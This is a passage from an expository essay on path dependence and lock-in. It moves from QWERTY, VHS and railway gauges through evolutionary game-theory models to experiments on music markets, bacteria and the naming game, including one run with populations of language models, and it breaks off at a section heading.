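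|---|---|---|
| First (harmless) | An early choice persists, but it was as good as any other | The formats were equally good and one of them had to win |
| Second (unforeseeable) | A better option existed, but nobody could have known that at the time | Betamax proved better only after VHS had taken over |
| Third (avoidable) | People knew of a better option and had a workable way to reach it, but did not | Most buyers preferred Betamax, but none knew that the others did too |

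As Liebowitz and Margolis understand equilibrium economics, people take the gains they know about and can reach, so only an avoidable loss contradicts it. A harmless choice fits the theory because there is no gain to take, and an unforeseeable mistake fits because nobody knew of the gain. But somebody could have made money by ending an avoidable loss, as the owner of the better technology could in Arthur's example. Liebowitz and Margolis think such losses are rare, because they occur only when someone who knows which option is better fails to profit from it and buyers consider only their own immediate payoff.

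Liebowitz and Margolis defend the efficiency of markets, but they accept that a theory of efficiency cannot be used to predict which equilibrium will result when several standards are equally good. A forecaster therefore needs to know the history even when the path dependence is harmless. The same would be true of AI assistants if, as MacAskill and Davidson suggest, the public could get used to either an obedient one or a principled one.

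Betamax led the real video contest at first. Sony started selling it in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Sony had offered the format to its competitor JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, but when the three compared machines in April 1976, Sony's representatives thought JVC's VHS was a copy of Betamax. The chief difference was the cassette. Sony had made its cassette the size of a paperback, which was easy to carry but held only an hour, while JVC's larger one held two hours, enough for a film.

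RCA wanted a machine that could record a football game, and six weeks later Matsushita had a VHS recorder that ran for four hours. RCA launched it in the summer of 1977 for $1,000, and Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996. VHS was ahead in the United States within months and outselling Betamax by more than two to one by mid-1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. In four comparisons in *Consumer Reports*, VHS won twice, Betamax won once and one was a tie, which doesn't support the belief that Betamax had the better picture.

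Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that buyers preferred VHS's longer tape and that the market moved to the better format despite Betamax's head start. Puffert agrees that they refuted the claim that VHS was inferior, but he thinks they neglected how adoption by some firms encouraged adoption by others. He cites Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors joined VHS partly because they saw others joining. Film rental became important only after VHS was well ahead, and it then drove Betamax out of the market. Puffert also suspects that Sony's early inability to fit a football game on a cassette mattered long after Sony had solved the problem. Liebowitz later replied that VHS's larger cassette was a lasting advantage, since it gave a better picture at any given playing time. On either account, this looks like harmless path dependence at most.

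### David's answers, and the test of remediability

David thought economists were wasting their time on the keyboard, which he had meant only as an illustration. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, which occurs when a market misses an outcome that would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. The island's rule of the road is path dependent but isn't a market failure, and overfishing is a market failure that doesn't require path dependence. So proof that QWERTY is efficient would not refute path dependence. He was right, but his critics had good reason to check his story, because he had himself called QWERTY the wrong system and the ten-day claim had helped make the story famous.

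David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, also attacks remediability, the idea that a loss counts as inefficient only if it could feasibly have been corrected. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists would not have changed its keyboards if a better one existed. David considers this circular, since it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct the failure. A change that would benefit users as a whole may not pay for the firm that goes first. He also thinks the burden of proof belongs with the sceptics, who believe the best option won, because economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win when network effects are present.

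The test of remediability comes close to ruling out inefficient lock-in by definition. If people stay with a poor standard because it would cost too much to get everyone to move together, Liebowitz and Margolis count that cost like any other and conclude that staying is efficient. But every lock-in persists because leaving costs people too much. A lock-in can therefore fail the test only if somebody has, or once had, a worthwhile way to coordinate the move and did not use it. Such cases are possible, so the test isn't quite empty. It is sensible for a government, which should replace a standard only if the benefits exceed all the costs of doing so, but it is a poor guide to how much worse off an early choice has left people.

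David argues that those costs are easy to miss because, at any given moment, patching an old system is often cheaper than replacing it. Each patch looks like a good decision, and nobody adds up the cost of them all. His example is the millennium bug, which arose because programmers had stored years as two digits. He expected it to cost about $300 billion to fix.

Britain's coal wagons are the strongest candidate for an avoidable loss. Well into the twentieth century, the railways hauled coal in very small wagons, many of them owned by the collieries. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law made them either carry the collieries'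 wagons at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised coal and the railways following the Second World War. A loss of that size would be important whether or not the case passes Liebowitz and Margolis's test, but Puffert isn't sure that it does, because Scott did not ask whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble.

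### Railway gauge

Railway track width is a better case than the keyboard because many regions had to choose a width, often independently. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) compares what happened in each region.

George Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches might have stayed local if he had not won the contract for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and was the first line designed entirely for steam locomotives. He kept his tramway gauge, adding only half an inch to give the wheels more room, whereas the rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Other engineers modelled their railways on the new line. Stephenson's protégés also used its gauge on lines that did not connect to it, and Parliament for a time specified it in the acts that authorised new railways. Belgium, France, Austria and several German and Italian states adopted it too, in some places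 simply because they were buying British locomotives.

By the mid-1830s some locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge cramped, and some engineers expected a broader one to give a faster and smoother ride. Many of them used Stephenson's gauge anyway, because railways had to unload and reload freight wherever two gauges met. A few short British lines tried 5 feet or 5 feet 6 inches and converted as soon as the Stephenson network reached them. In North America, according to Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, engineers nearly always matched the gauge of an existing railway in the area and generally followed their own preferences where there was none.

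Regions that chose a different gauge from their neighbours mostly expected little traffic with them. Isambard Kingdom Brunel gave the Great Western Railway, which ran west from London, a gauge of 7 feet because he thought it would form a self-contained district. He was wrong, and the company converted its lines between 1868 and 1892. The Netherlands, Baden, Russia and Spain all chose broad gauges in the late 1830s and 1840s and later regretted it. The Netherlands, which was losing trade to Belgium, and Baden both converted in the 1850s, while their networks were still small. Russia and Spain had little traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks had grown large, and they still have broad gauges. One estimate put the cost of converting Spain's network at $5 billion.

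By the 1860s, North America had nine regions with different standard track gauges. Most of Ohio used a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches because the promoters of an early railway there had bought a New Jersey locomotive, reportedly for its unusual whistle, and built the track to fit it. A train starting from an average point on the network could reach 18 percent of it without a change of gauge in 1865, 42 percent in 1870 and 90 percent in 1890.

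Much of this improvement came from deliberate bargaining. In 1866 two railways paid a third, in Ontario, to lay an extra rail so that their trains could travel over its line. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio in 1869 and narrowed their gauge, which made it more profitable for other lines to follow. The South was the last region to convert, after its 14 main remaining railways agreed to do so together, and it changed 15,000 miles of track in 1885 and 1886.

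Puffert takes a middle position because this history supports both sides. As Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, companies removed much of the costly diversity in gauges by paying one another, merging and coordinating. But every region that unified did so on one of its earliest gauges. Puffert built a computer model in which the builders of each new railway weigh their engineer's preference against the gauges of neighbouring lines. In most runs, large regions settled on a single gauge while the continent remained divided, and the pattern depended on which lines were built first. Allowing the railways to bargain improved the outcome in many cases but not all. He concludes that path dependence arises when people cannot foresee the consequences of a choice, or cannot capture enough of the gains from changing it. The builders of the first American railways, for example, saw them as substitutes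 for canals and did not foresee that they would form a continental network.

Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a reviewer of Puffert's later book who thinks the history refutes an extreme version of Liebowitz and Margolis's position, in which everyone has perfect foresight. Klein objects that Liebowitz and Margolis never assumed this. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement over railway gauge, since Puffert doesn't accuse the builders of ignoring anything they could have known. He also doesn't think the standard width itself has done much harm, since even the engineers who prefer a broader gauge expect only a small gain from it. The larger losses came from having several gauges at once.

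### Nuclear reactors, and how often this happens

Most civilian nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Puffert summarises a 1990 article in which the economist Robin Cowan argued that these reactors became dominant because of the Cold War. The design came from submarines, and the American government hurried it into civilian use to demonstrate a peaceful side to nuclear technology, without waiting to find out which design was most efficient. After that, engineers had so much more experience with light water that it remained the sensible choice for each new reactor. Cowan thought there were good scientific reasons to believe that other designs might have overtaken it if they had been developed as much. Liebowitz and Margolis object to arguments of this kind in general because nobody can know what engineers would have learned from research they never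 did. Their objection weakens the claim that light water is inferior, but not the claim that an early political decision settled which reactors got built.

QWERTY and Stephenson's gauge both lasted long after the conditions that produced them had gone, and comparing regions makes it hard to explain their gauges without history. The evidence that lock-in caused large, avoidable losses is much weaker. QWERTY may slow a trained typist by a few percent, VHS was probably the better product, and only the coal wagons involved both a large loss and a known remedy. Scholars also picked these cases because they looked odd, so the cases cannot show how common lock-in is. David called that question open in 1985.

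## Why random change can erase history, and when it cannot

Historical cases cover at most a couple of centuries. In the early 1990s, several game theorists asked what would happen over a far longer period if people usually chose the option with the highest payoff but occasionally chose another. They found that a population would spend almost all its time at one outcome, wherever it had started, and that a forecaster could identify that outcome from the payoffs. This is the strongest theoretical case for equilibrium prediction, and the kind of result Paul Samuelson had hoped for as a young theorist.

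### One game with two equilibria

Suppose everyone in a population uses one of two options, A or B, and interacts with the others at random. Let x be the share of people using A. A user of A gets a payoff of k·x, and a user of B gets g + k·(1 − x). The feedback strength, k, is how much an option gains from being common. The selective advantage, g, is how much better B does when both are equally common.

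A pays more than B when

k·x > g + k·(1 − x)

which rearranges to 2k·x > g + k, or

x > (1 + g/k)/2

A keeps its users only while its share stays above this threshold. If g is greater than k, the threshold is above 1, so even when everybody uses A, the first person to switch to B is better off. B therefore wins from any starting share, and a forecaster who knows g and k can predict this without knowing the history.

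If g is between 0 and k, the threshold is between one half and 1. A population moves to A if it starts above the threshold and to B if it starts below, and both outcomes sustain themselves. With g = 1 and k = 4, for example, the threshold is 62.5 percent. When everyone uses A, each person gets 4 and would get only 1 by switching alone, although everyone would get 5 if they all switched together.

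B is the risk-dominant option for any positive g, meaning it is the better choice when the other party is equally likely to take either option. In the example, A then has an expected payoff of 2 and B has 3. If the risk-dominant option always wins in the end, the two kinds of prediction disagree only when g is between 0 and k and the population starts above the threshold. An equilibrium forecaster then expects B, while someone who knows the history expects A.

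### How rare deviations choose between them

Kandori, Mailath and Rob argued for B in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). They added mutations, which are small, independent chances that a person takes the other option regardless of its payoff. Mutations could represent mistakes, experiments, or newcomers who don't know the local custom. Arthur's barriers are absorbing because his adopters never deviate this way.

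*History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 1998) presents a simplified version of the model. Each period starts with everyone using the same option. Each person then deviates with some small probability, say 5 percent. Everyone then looks at the resulting share of people using each option and takes whichever option has the higher payoff, so the population either returns to its original option or moves together to the other one.

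Suppose ten people all use A, with g = 1 and k = 4. If three of them deviate, A still has 70 percent, which is above the threshold of 62.5 percent, and they return to A. If four deviate, A falls to 60 percent and everyone moves to B. The chance that at least four deviate in the same period is about 0.00103, so A lasts roughly 1,000 periods on average. Once everyone uses B, seven people must deviate in the same period to bring A's share back above the threshold, and the chance of that is about one in 12 million.

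The population will therefore switch between A and B forever, but it will spend about 12,500 times as long at B as at A. In a randomly chosen period in the distant future, it will almost certainly be at B, whichever option came first. The process is ergodic, meaning that early events don't affect its long-run averages.

B's dominance grows as deviations get rarer. With a small deviation rate ε, the chance of leaving A is roughly 210·ε⁴ and the chance of leaving B is roughly 120·ε⁷. Their ratio is 1.75/ε³, so halving ε multiplies the ratio of time at B to time at A by about eight. As ε approaches zero, the fraction of time spent at B approaches 1, so B is called stochastically stable. Theorists still find the stable outcome by comparing how hard each candidate is to escape, as in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026).

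Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion for people who know much less. In his model, different people play the game each time, and they choose the best reply to an incomplete record of past play. When mistakes are very rare, they typically play one equilibrium almost all the time. In games with two options, this is again the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The risk-dominant option isn't always the best one. It is in the game with g and k, where everyone gets g + k at B and only k at A. But Sandholm gives another game in which two people get 5 each if both choose Up and 2 each if both choose Down. If they choose differently, the one who chose Up gets nothing and the other gets 4. Against someone who is equally likely to do either, Up yields 2.5 on average and Down yields 3, so Down is risk-dominant. Rare deviations would keep this population at a payoff of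 2 almost all the time, although 5 is available, so an equilibrium forecast can be correct and still predict a bad outcome.

### Why numbers matter

The argument depends on enough people deviating at once, which is much less likely in a larger population. If a hundred people use A, at least 38 must deviate in the same period before the group leaves A. At a 5 percent deviation rate, the chance of this in any given period is about one in 10²³. Even if a period lasted only a second, the expected wait would be more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. B would still be the stochastically stable outcome, but a forecast of B would be wrong for any period anyone cares about.

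In *Muddling Through*, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1994) call the two time scales the "long run" and the "ultralong run." In the long run, a population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started. History stops mattering only in the ultralong run, when random shocks have pushed the population back and forth between equilibria often enough. A model without randomness describes the long run well but the ultralong run badly.

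The hundred users of A meet every condition of the Ergodic Theorem that Page cites, but their history affects them for so long that the long-run forecast isn't useful.

### What happens when the population grows

Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, describe a case where the theorem doesn't apply. In their model, the population grows and newcomers take whichever option has the higher payoff when they arrive, so the chances of moving between A and B change over time.

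Their proof starts from how quickly those chances fall as people are added. Suppose that each person deviates with probability ε and that the population moves if a share a of its members deviate together. In a large population of N people, the chance of this shrinks roughly like ρ^N, where

ρ = (ε/a)^a × ((1 − ε)/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

With g = 1, k = 4 and ε = 0.05, leaving A requires a = 0.375, which gives ρ = 0.61. Leaving B requires a = 0.625, which gives ρ = 0.29. Each additional person therefore cuts the chance of leaving A by about 39 percent and the chance of leaving B by about 71 percent.

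The population eventually settles only if these chances, summed over all future periods, have a finite total. If the chance of leaving A in period t is 1/t, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, so the population never stays at A for good. If the chance is 1/t², the total is less than 1.65, so departures eventually stop. At the boundary, 0.61^N equals 1/t, which makes N about 2.02 times the natural logarithm of t. The same calculation for B gives 0.81 times the logarithm.

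| Size of the population at time t | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit, but more slowly than 0.81 ln t | It moves back and forth forever, but the chance of finding it at B approaches 1 |
| Grows faster than 0.81 ln t but more slowly than 2.02 ln t | It eventually settles at B for good |
| Grows faster than 2.02 ln t | It settles for good, and either option can win |

Very slow growth strengthens the case for equilibrium prediction. In a fixed population, B is in use most of the time, but with very slow growth (the second row) it is certain to win permanently. As the population grows, the chance of leaving B falls much faster than the chance of leaving A. With ten people, leaving B is about 12,500 times less likely than leaving A, and with a hundred it is about 10³² times less likely.

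But a logarithm grows slowly. A population of 2.02 ln t has 14 members after 1,000 periods, 28 after a million and 42 after a billion. Sandholm and Pauzner reasonably expect most growing populations to grow faster than this, which puts those populations in the last row.

Their main result is that, as deviations become rarer, the probability that the population never leaves the equilibrium where it began approaches 1, provided the population grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. Any such growth is eventually enough because the growth rates that mark the boundaries fall towards zero with the deviation rate. Growth limits the total chance of a departure in the distant future, and rarer deviations shrink the chance in each of the early periods, when the population is still small. Making deviations rarer therefore preserves whichever option came first in a growing population,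 whereas in a fixed population it gives B nearly all of the time.

If the population grows fast enough, there is a real chance that B never takes over. In a fixed population of a hundred, B does take over eventually, but the wait is too long for anyone to see it happen.

Real populations don't grow forever, so the result for a limited period is more useful. In the example, a fixed population of 38 people who all start at A has less than a 1 percent chance of leaving A within a million periods. With 66 people, the chance stays below 1 percent over a trillion periods. Sandholm and Pauzner conclude that we should expect history to matter unless the time span is more than exponentially large relative to the population.

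A fixed population can also settle if its members deviate less and less often, perhaps because a custom becomes second nature. In a population of ten, the chance of leaving A is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the deviation rate. If the deviation rate more than halves each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold, departures from A eventually stop.

Sandholm and Pauzner illustrate their result with QWERTY and repeat the claim that another layout is at least 20 percent more efficient. The typing tests don't support that figure, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because an early standard is protected whenever g is smaller than k, whatever the difference in efficiency.

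This requires newcomers to follow the custom they find. If a hundred people use A and 61 newcomers arrive together, all using B, A's share drops to 62.1 percent, which is low enough that everyone moves to B. Sandholm and Pauzner allow newcomers to choose more freely, but only if there is a limit on how many ignore the existing custom at once. A small group can preserve its first choice for a very long time if it grows steadily, but may not if it takes in a large group with different habits.

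### When people respond only to a few others

In the models so far, each person responds to the whole population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, agrees that history largely determines the outcome when such a population is large, but finds that equilibrium predictions are much more reliable when people interact only with a few neighbours.

Suppose the hundred users of A stand in a circle and each deals only with the person on either side. A single neighbour using B is then enough to make B the better choice, because x is one half, so A yields a payoff of 2 and B yields 3.

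If two adjacent people deviate to B in the same period, each has a neighbour using B, so both stay with it. The people on either side of the pair now also have a neighbour using B, so they switch. If nobody else deviates, two more people switch each period, and all hundred use B after 49 periods. At a 5 percent deviation rate, the chance that some adjacent pair deviates together is about one in five in any period. The switch to B therefore takes dozens of periods, rather than the 10²³ it took when everyone responded to everyone.

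The change is also very hard to reverse. As long as two adjacent users of B remain, B will spread again, so at least half the circle would have to deviate at once to bring back A. A larger population makes A harder to restore, but two people are still enough to establish B. B takes longer to establish when each person has more neighbours, but Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains that the wait depends on the size of the neighbourhood, not the population. Sandholm and Pauzner acknowledge that their result would probably fail if the population grew while neighbourhoods stayed the same size.

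Change can also be fast when it happens in stages. *Basins of Attraction* (Ellison 2000) shows that a population moves more quickly if it can stop at stable intermediate states. Suppose the hundred people are split into ten groups of ten and deal only with their own group. Each group leaves A after about 1,000 periods on average, and all ten have left after about 3,000. Change never requires 38 people to deviate together, because a group that has moved to B stays there while others are still at A.

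In Young's model, someone who looks at only ten past choices will switch from A to B if four of them are B, however many people there are. A few mistakes close together can therefore move the population from A to B, because later players may see them and choose B themselves, adding to the record. Sandholm and Pauzner note that population growth would have no effect in this model.

Sandholm compared several theories that forecast outcomes without using history and judged that only those with local interaction are credible on a human time scale. So it matters in each case whether people respond to everyone or to a few others. A typist in the 1890s needed a layout that employers generally used, which is close to responding to everyone. A family choosing a home language may respond more to its neighbours than to the country as a whole.

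Local interaction doesn't always favour the risk-dominant option, though. Sandholm describes a version, based on work by Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen, where people can use both options for a fee, as someone might learn two languages. If the fee is low enough, the population ends up with the option that gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it. In the game with Up and Down, everyone then gets 5 instead of 2. So whether options can coexist, the question Page raises, affects which equilibrium the population reaches as well as whether history matters.

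### Who deviates, and whether they do it together

The forecast of B also assumes that people deviate equally often from either option, and unequal rates can reverse it. Weidenholzer reports an objection by the economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman that people may make more mistakes, or experiment more, when they are unhappy with how things are.

In the game with ten people, suppose that users of B still deviate 5 percent of the time but users of A do so only 0.25 percent of the time. Leaving A still takes four deviations and leaving B still takes seven, but four deviations by users of A are now less likely than seven by users of B. The population therefore spends about 91 percent of its time at A, even though the payoffs haven't changed. A forecaster who knows only g and k would get this wrong, and would need to find out why people deviate. In a large population with local interaction,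 this problem mostly disappears, because B needs only a small cluster to spread, while the number of deviations A needs grows with the population.

Binmore and Samuelson also question where the randomness comes from. People in their model are "muddlers". After a run of bad luck, they sometimes give up an option that works well and copy somebody else. A single mutation can start the process, and ordinary mistakes in learning may then carry the population to another equilibrium. This greatly shortens the wait for a switch. It can also change which equilibrium the population reaches, since muddlers sometimes end up at the one with the highest payoff when it differs from the risk-dominant one.

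People may also differ in how much risk they will accept, and the population may then not settle on a single option. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) considers two groups with different thresholds for joining an option. Suppose half the population will join once 20 percent of people use it, and the other half only once 80 percent do. The first half can then use the option while the second half doesn't. Ending this split takes deviations by 30 percent of the population, but when everyone uses the same option, deviations by 20 percent are enough to create the split. The split is therefore the stochastically stable outcome, and this can be true even when everyone would gain from using the same option.

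Lock-in depends most on the assumption that people deviate independently, which makes 38 deviations among a hundred people very improbable. But a scandal, a new law or a sudden shortage can unsettle everyone at once. Suppose that once every 1,000 periods, such a shock leaves each person equally likely to choose A or B. Among a hundred users of A, at least 38 will then choose B about 99.4 percent of the time, so A lasts only about 1,000 periods. Among a hundred users of B, at least 63 will choose A only 0.6 percent of the time. The population again spends over 99 percent of its time at B, and adding more people no longer protects A.

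A shock of this sort puts people in the situation that defines risk dominance, where the other party could choose either option. Other shocks push people toward a particular option. The railways of the American South, for example, agreed on a gauge before converting together, and such an agreement can establish A as easily as B.

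## What happens when history is run many times

Theorists can run a model many times, but they can observe only one real history. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine trying to convince a fan that it could just as easily have flopped. The fan can reply that the publishers misjudged it and that it was what people wanted. Settling the argument would require rerunning history from the day of publication several times and counting how often the book became a hit.

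### Why better records would not help

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) prove in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* that even a complete record of one history may not show whether success came from talent or path dependence. For every model in which success comes from fixed talent plus luck, a path-dependent model without talent predicts exactly the same records.

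The Polya urn is the simplest case. Each maroon ball drawn stands for a success in a writer's career and each brown ball for a failure, so every success makes the next one more likely. In an alternative model, each writer has a talent p, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each of her books succeeds with probability p regardless of how the earlier ones did. The chance of three successes and then a failure is the average of p³(1 − p) over all values of p, which is 1/4 − 1/5, or 1/20, the same as in the urn.

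The two models also give the same odds for her next book. After three successes and a failure, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, so the chance of another success is two in three. Someone who believes in talent would treat her record as evidence about p and also get two in three. Following thousands of writers for life wouldn't help distinguish the models, because the odds of any sequence of successes and failures are the same under both.

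The urn model and the talent model predict different effects if someone intervenes. If a publisher arranged a first success for a writer chosen at random, her later chances would improve in the urn model but not in the talent model. If the same writer could live her career again, her long-run success rate would be about the same in the talent model, because it depends on her talent, but could be completely different in the urn model.

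The proof also covers outcomes that vary by degree. Suppose a book's quality is the author's talent plus luck, and the two vary equally. If an author's first book is 2 points above average, her second will on average be 1 point above, because half of the first book's excess was probably luck. A model in which all authors are equally talented makes the same prediction if half of the first book's excess carries over to the second, perhaps because a success brings a better editor.

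Conversely, fixed talent can explain only some path-dependent results. If talent is fixed and luck is independent each time, all orderings of the same successes and failures are equally likely. A record can therefore rule out this kind of talent if order matters, or if success makes later failure more likely. In Page's urn where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, the first two draws match only one time in three, but fixed talents would make them match at least half the time.

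Evidence for lock-in usually consists of an early leader staying ahead, which fits both lock-in and convergence. For example, if assistants of one character keep outselling the rest, we may not be able to tell from sales figures whether people prefer that character or have just got used to it. In 2010 the management scholars Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand urged researchers to study path dependence less through historical case studies and more through simulations, experiments and counterfactual analysis. Puffert's comparison of railway regions is closer to rerunning history than most case studies are, but luck wasn't the only difference between the regions, and they often copied one another.

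### Eight versions of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same history eight times. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Two experiments drew 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans. In each experiment, the site put a random fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

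The independent group's downloads measured quality, meaning what people liked when they couldn't see anyone else's choices. If quality alone determined success, the eight worlds' charts would have differed only as much as the tastes of any two groups of 700 people do. To estimate that difference, the experimenters made the independent group twice the size of a world, split it at random into halves, and repeated the split 1,000 times. A song's share of the downloads differed more between two worlds than between two halves of the independent group. The popular songs were also further ahead of the unpopular ones in all eight worlds than in the independent group.

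In the first experiment, the site arranged the songs at random in a grid, with download counts beside them. In the second, it listed the songs by popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The charts were more unequal in the second experiment, and varied more from one world to another.

Salganik and colleagues found that songs near the top of the independent chart seldom did badly and songs near the bottom seldom did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. In a 2007 article in the *New York Times*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five for quality had only a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five.

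These markets were small: in the first experiment, the average song received about 17 downloads in each world, so a few enthusiastic early visitors could make a large difference. Real markets have more buyers, but they also start small, and Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger where there is advertising and press coverage. The differences between the worlds had levelled off by the end, which suggests that more participants wouldn't have removed them. But equilibrium dependence strictly requires the charts to stay different forever, and experiments lasting less than three months can't show that they would.

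Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 people and got similar results. These participants were older and more international than the first group and had different tastes in music. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a harsher test with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters inverted the popularity chart and showed later visitors the false figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The model with g and k would predict this if the best songs had a selective advantage greater than the feedback strength and most of the others did not.

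### Replaying the evolution of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began a much longer experiment in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical flasks, with a small daily supply of glucose. His laboratory regularly freezes samples, so it can revive a population from any stage and let it evolve again.

Many of the same changes happened in every flask. All twelve populations evolved larger cells, and after 20,000 generations they grew about 70 percent faster than their ancestor on average. Anyone who knew that conditions in the flasks favored fast growth on glucose could have predicted the faster growth without knowing which mutations came first.

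The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to do so, after about 31,500 generations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether this was due to a very rare mutation that could have struck any population at any time, or whether earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among trillions of cells descended from the original ancestor or from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations, but some appeared among the descendants of later samples. The ability therefore depended on something that had happened in this population by about generation 20,000, long before it helped the bacteria eat citrate.

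History mattered less when conditions favoured citrate use more directly. In 2016, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew other *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured any cell able to use citrate, and the ability evolved within 100 generations. The same trait needed a long and particular history in Lenski's flasks, where the bacteria had glucose every day. Growth on glucose in Lenski's flasks was predictable over the same period, which suggests that it makes more sense to ask whether history determined a particular trait than whether it determined the whole outcome.

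### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Researchers have also rerun how conventions form, using an experiment called the naming game. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses a name without knowing the other's choice. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Nobody sees what the whole group is doing, yet a group of people who mix freely reliably settles on one name.

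Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how durable such a convention is. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to always use the same alternative. The rest of the group switched when this committed minority reached between 21 and 25 percent of the group.

That is fewer than the earlier theory would suggest. If two options are equally good and everyone responds to the whole population, at least half the population must change before anyone else has a reason to follow. But someone who remembers only a few recent meetings will sometimes meet several committed people in a row. Suppose that ordinary members of a large population copy the majority of the last three people they met. If a share c of the population is committed to the new name and a total share x is using it, then x stops changing when

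x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

For any x below 1, this rearranges to

c = x(1 − 2x)/((1 − x)(1 + 2x))

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/9, at x = 1/4. So if more than about 11 percent of people are committed, the new name keeps spreading until everyone uses it. If people copy the name used in most of their last five meetings, the committed minority has to be about 17 percent, and this threshold approaches 50 percent as they take more meetings into account.

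The figure from Centola's experiment therefore doesn't apply to every group. Published models put the critical minority anywhere from 10 to 40 percent, and its size also depends on how long the experimenter waits. In many of the simulations in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), committed agents move around a network and always win eventually, and their number affects only how long it takes.

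### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, and their main experiments used 24 copies of one model at a time. In each game, a copy, called an agent, chose from a list of ten letters. It won 100 points if its choice matched its partner's and lost 50 if it didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population. The experimenters reshuffled the list for every agent in every game, so letter order could not help the agents coordinate.

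Every model reached a convention, usually within 15 rounds. The experimenters ran the ten-letter game between 20 and 40 times with each model. Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites varied from model to model. If chance alone had determined the winner, each letter would have won about equally often.

Some of this came from preferences the agents already had. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and A always won. But a population could favour one option even when its members had no detectable preference for it at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M in 50.8 percent of their first choices and 48.7 percent of their second, both statistically indistinguishable from half. By the third choice, M had risen to 56.3 percent.

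The difference came from how agents responded to failure. After trying M and then Q and failing to match both times, an agent went back to M 85 percent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. A test that asked the model for a single choice would have missed this preference, which helped determine which convention the population adopted.

The same preferences affect how easily a minority can overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the committed minority needed ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name was already established. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the less favoured name with no committed agents at all. The favoured name is much harder to dislodge. It resembles the stochastically stable outcome in a population with rare deviations, except that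 here the switch to it can happen quickly enough to observe.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) also found that the size of the committed minority needed to cause a switch varied widely. It tested minorities of between 10 and 40 percent in twelve small models that anyone can download. Two models switched when the minority reached 20 percent, five needed 30 or 40 percent, and two did not switch even at 40 percent. None matched the human range, though the tests were too coarse for small differences from that range to mean much.

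The committed agents' position in the network also matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents using choice probabilities taken from four language models. In populations of 10,000 where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median minority needed was 3 percent if it consisted of the best-connected agents, 16 percent if it was chosen at random, and 35 percent if it consisted of the least-connected agents.

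### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

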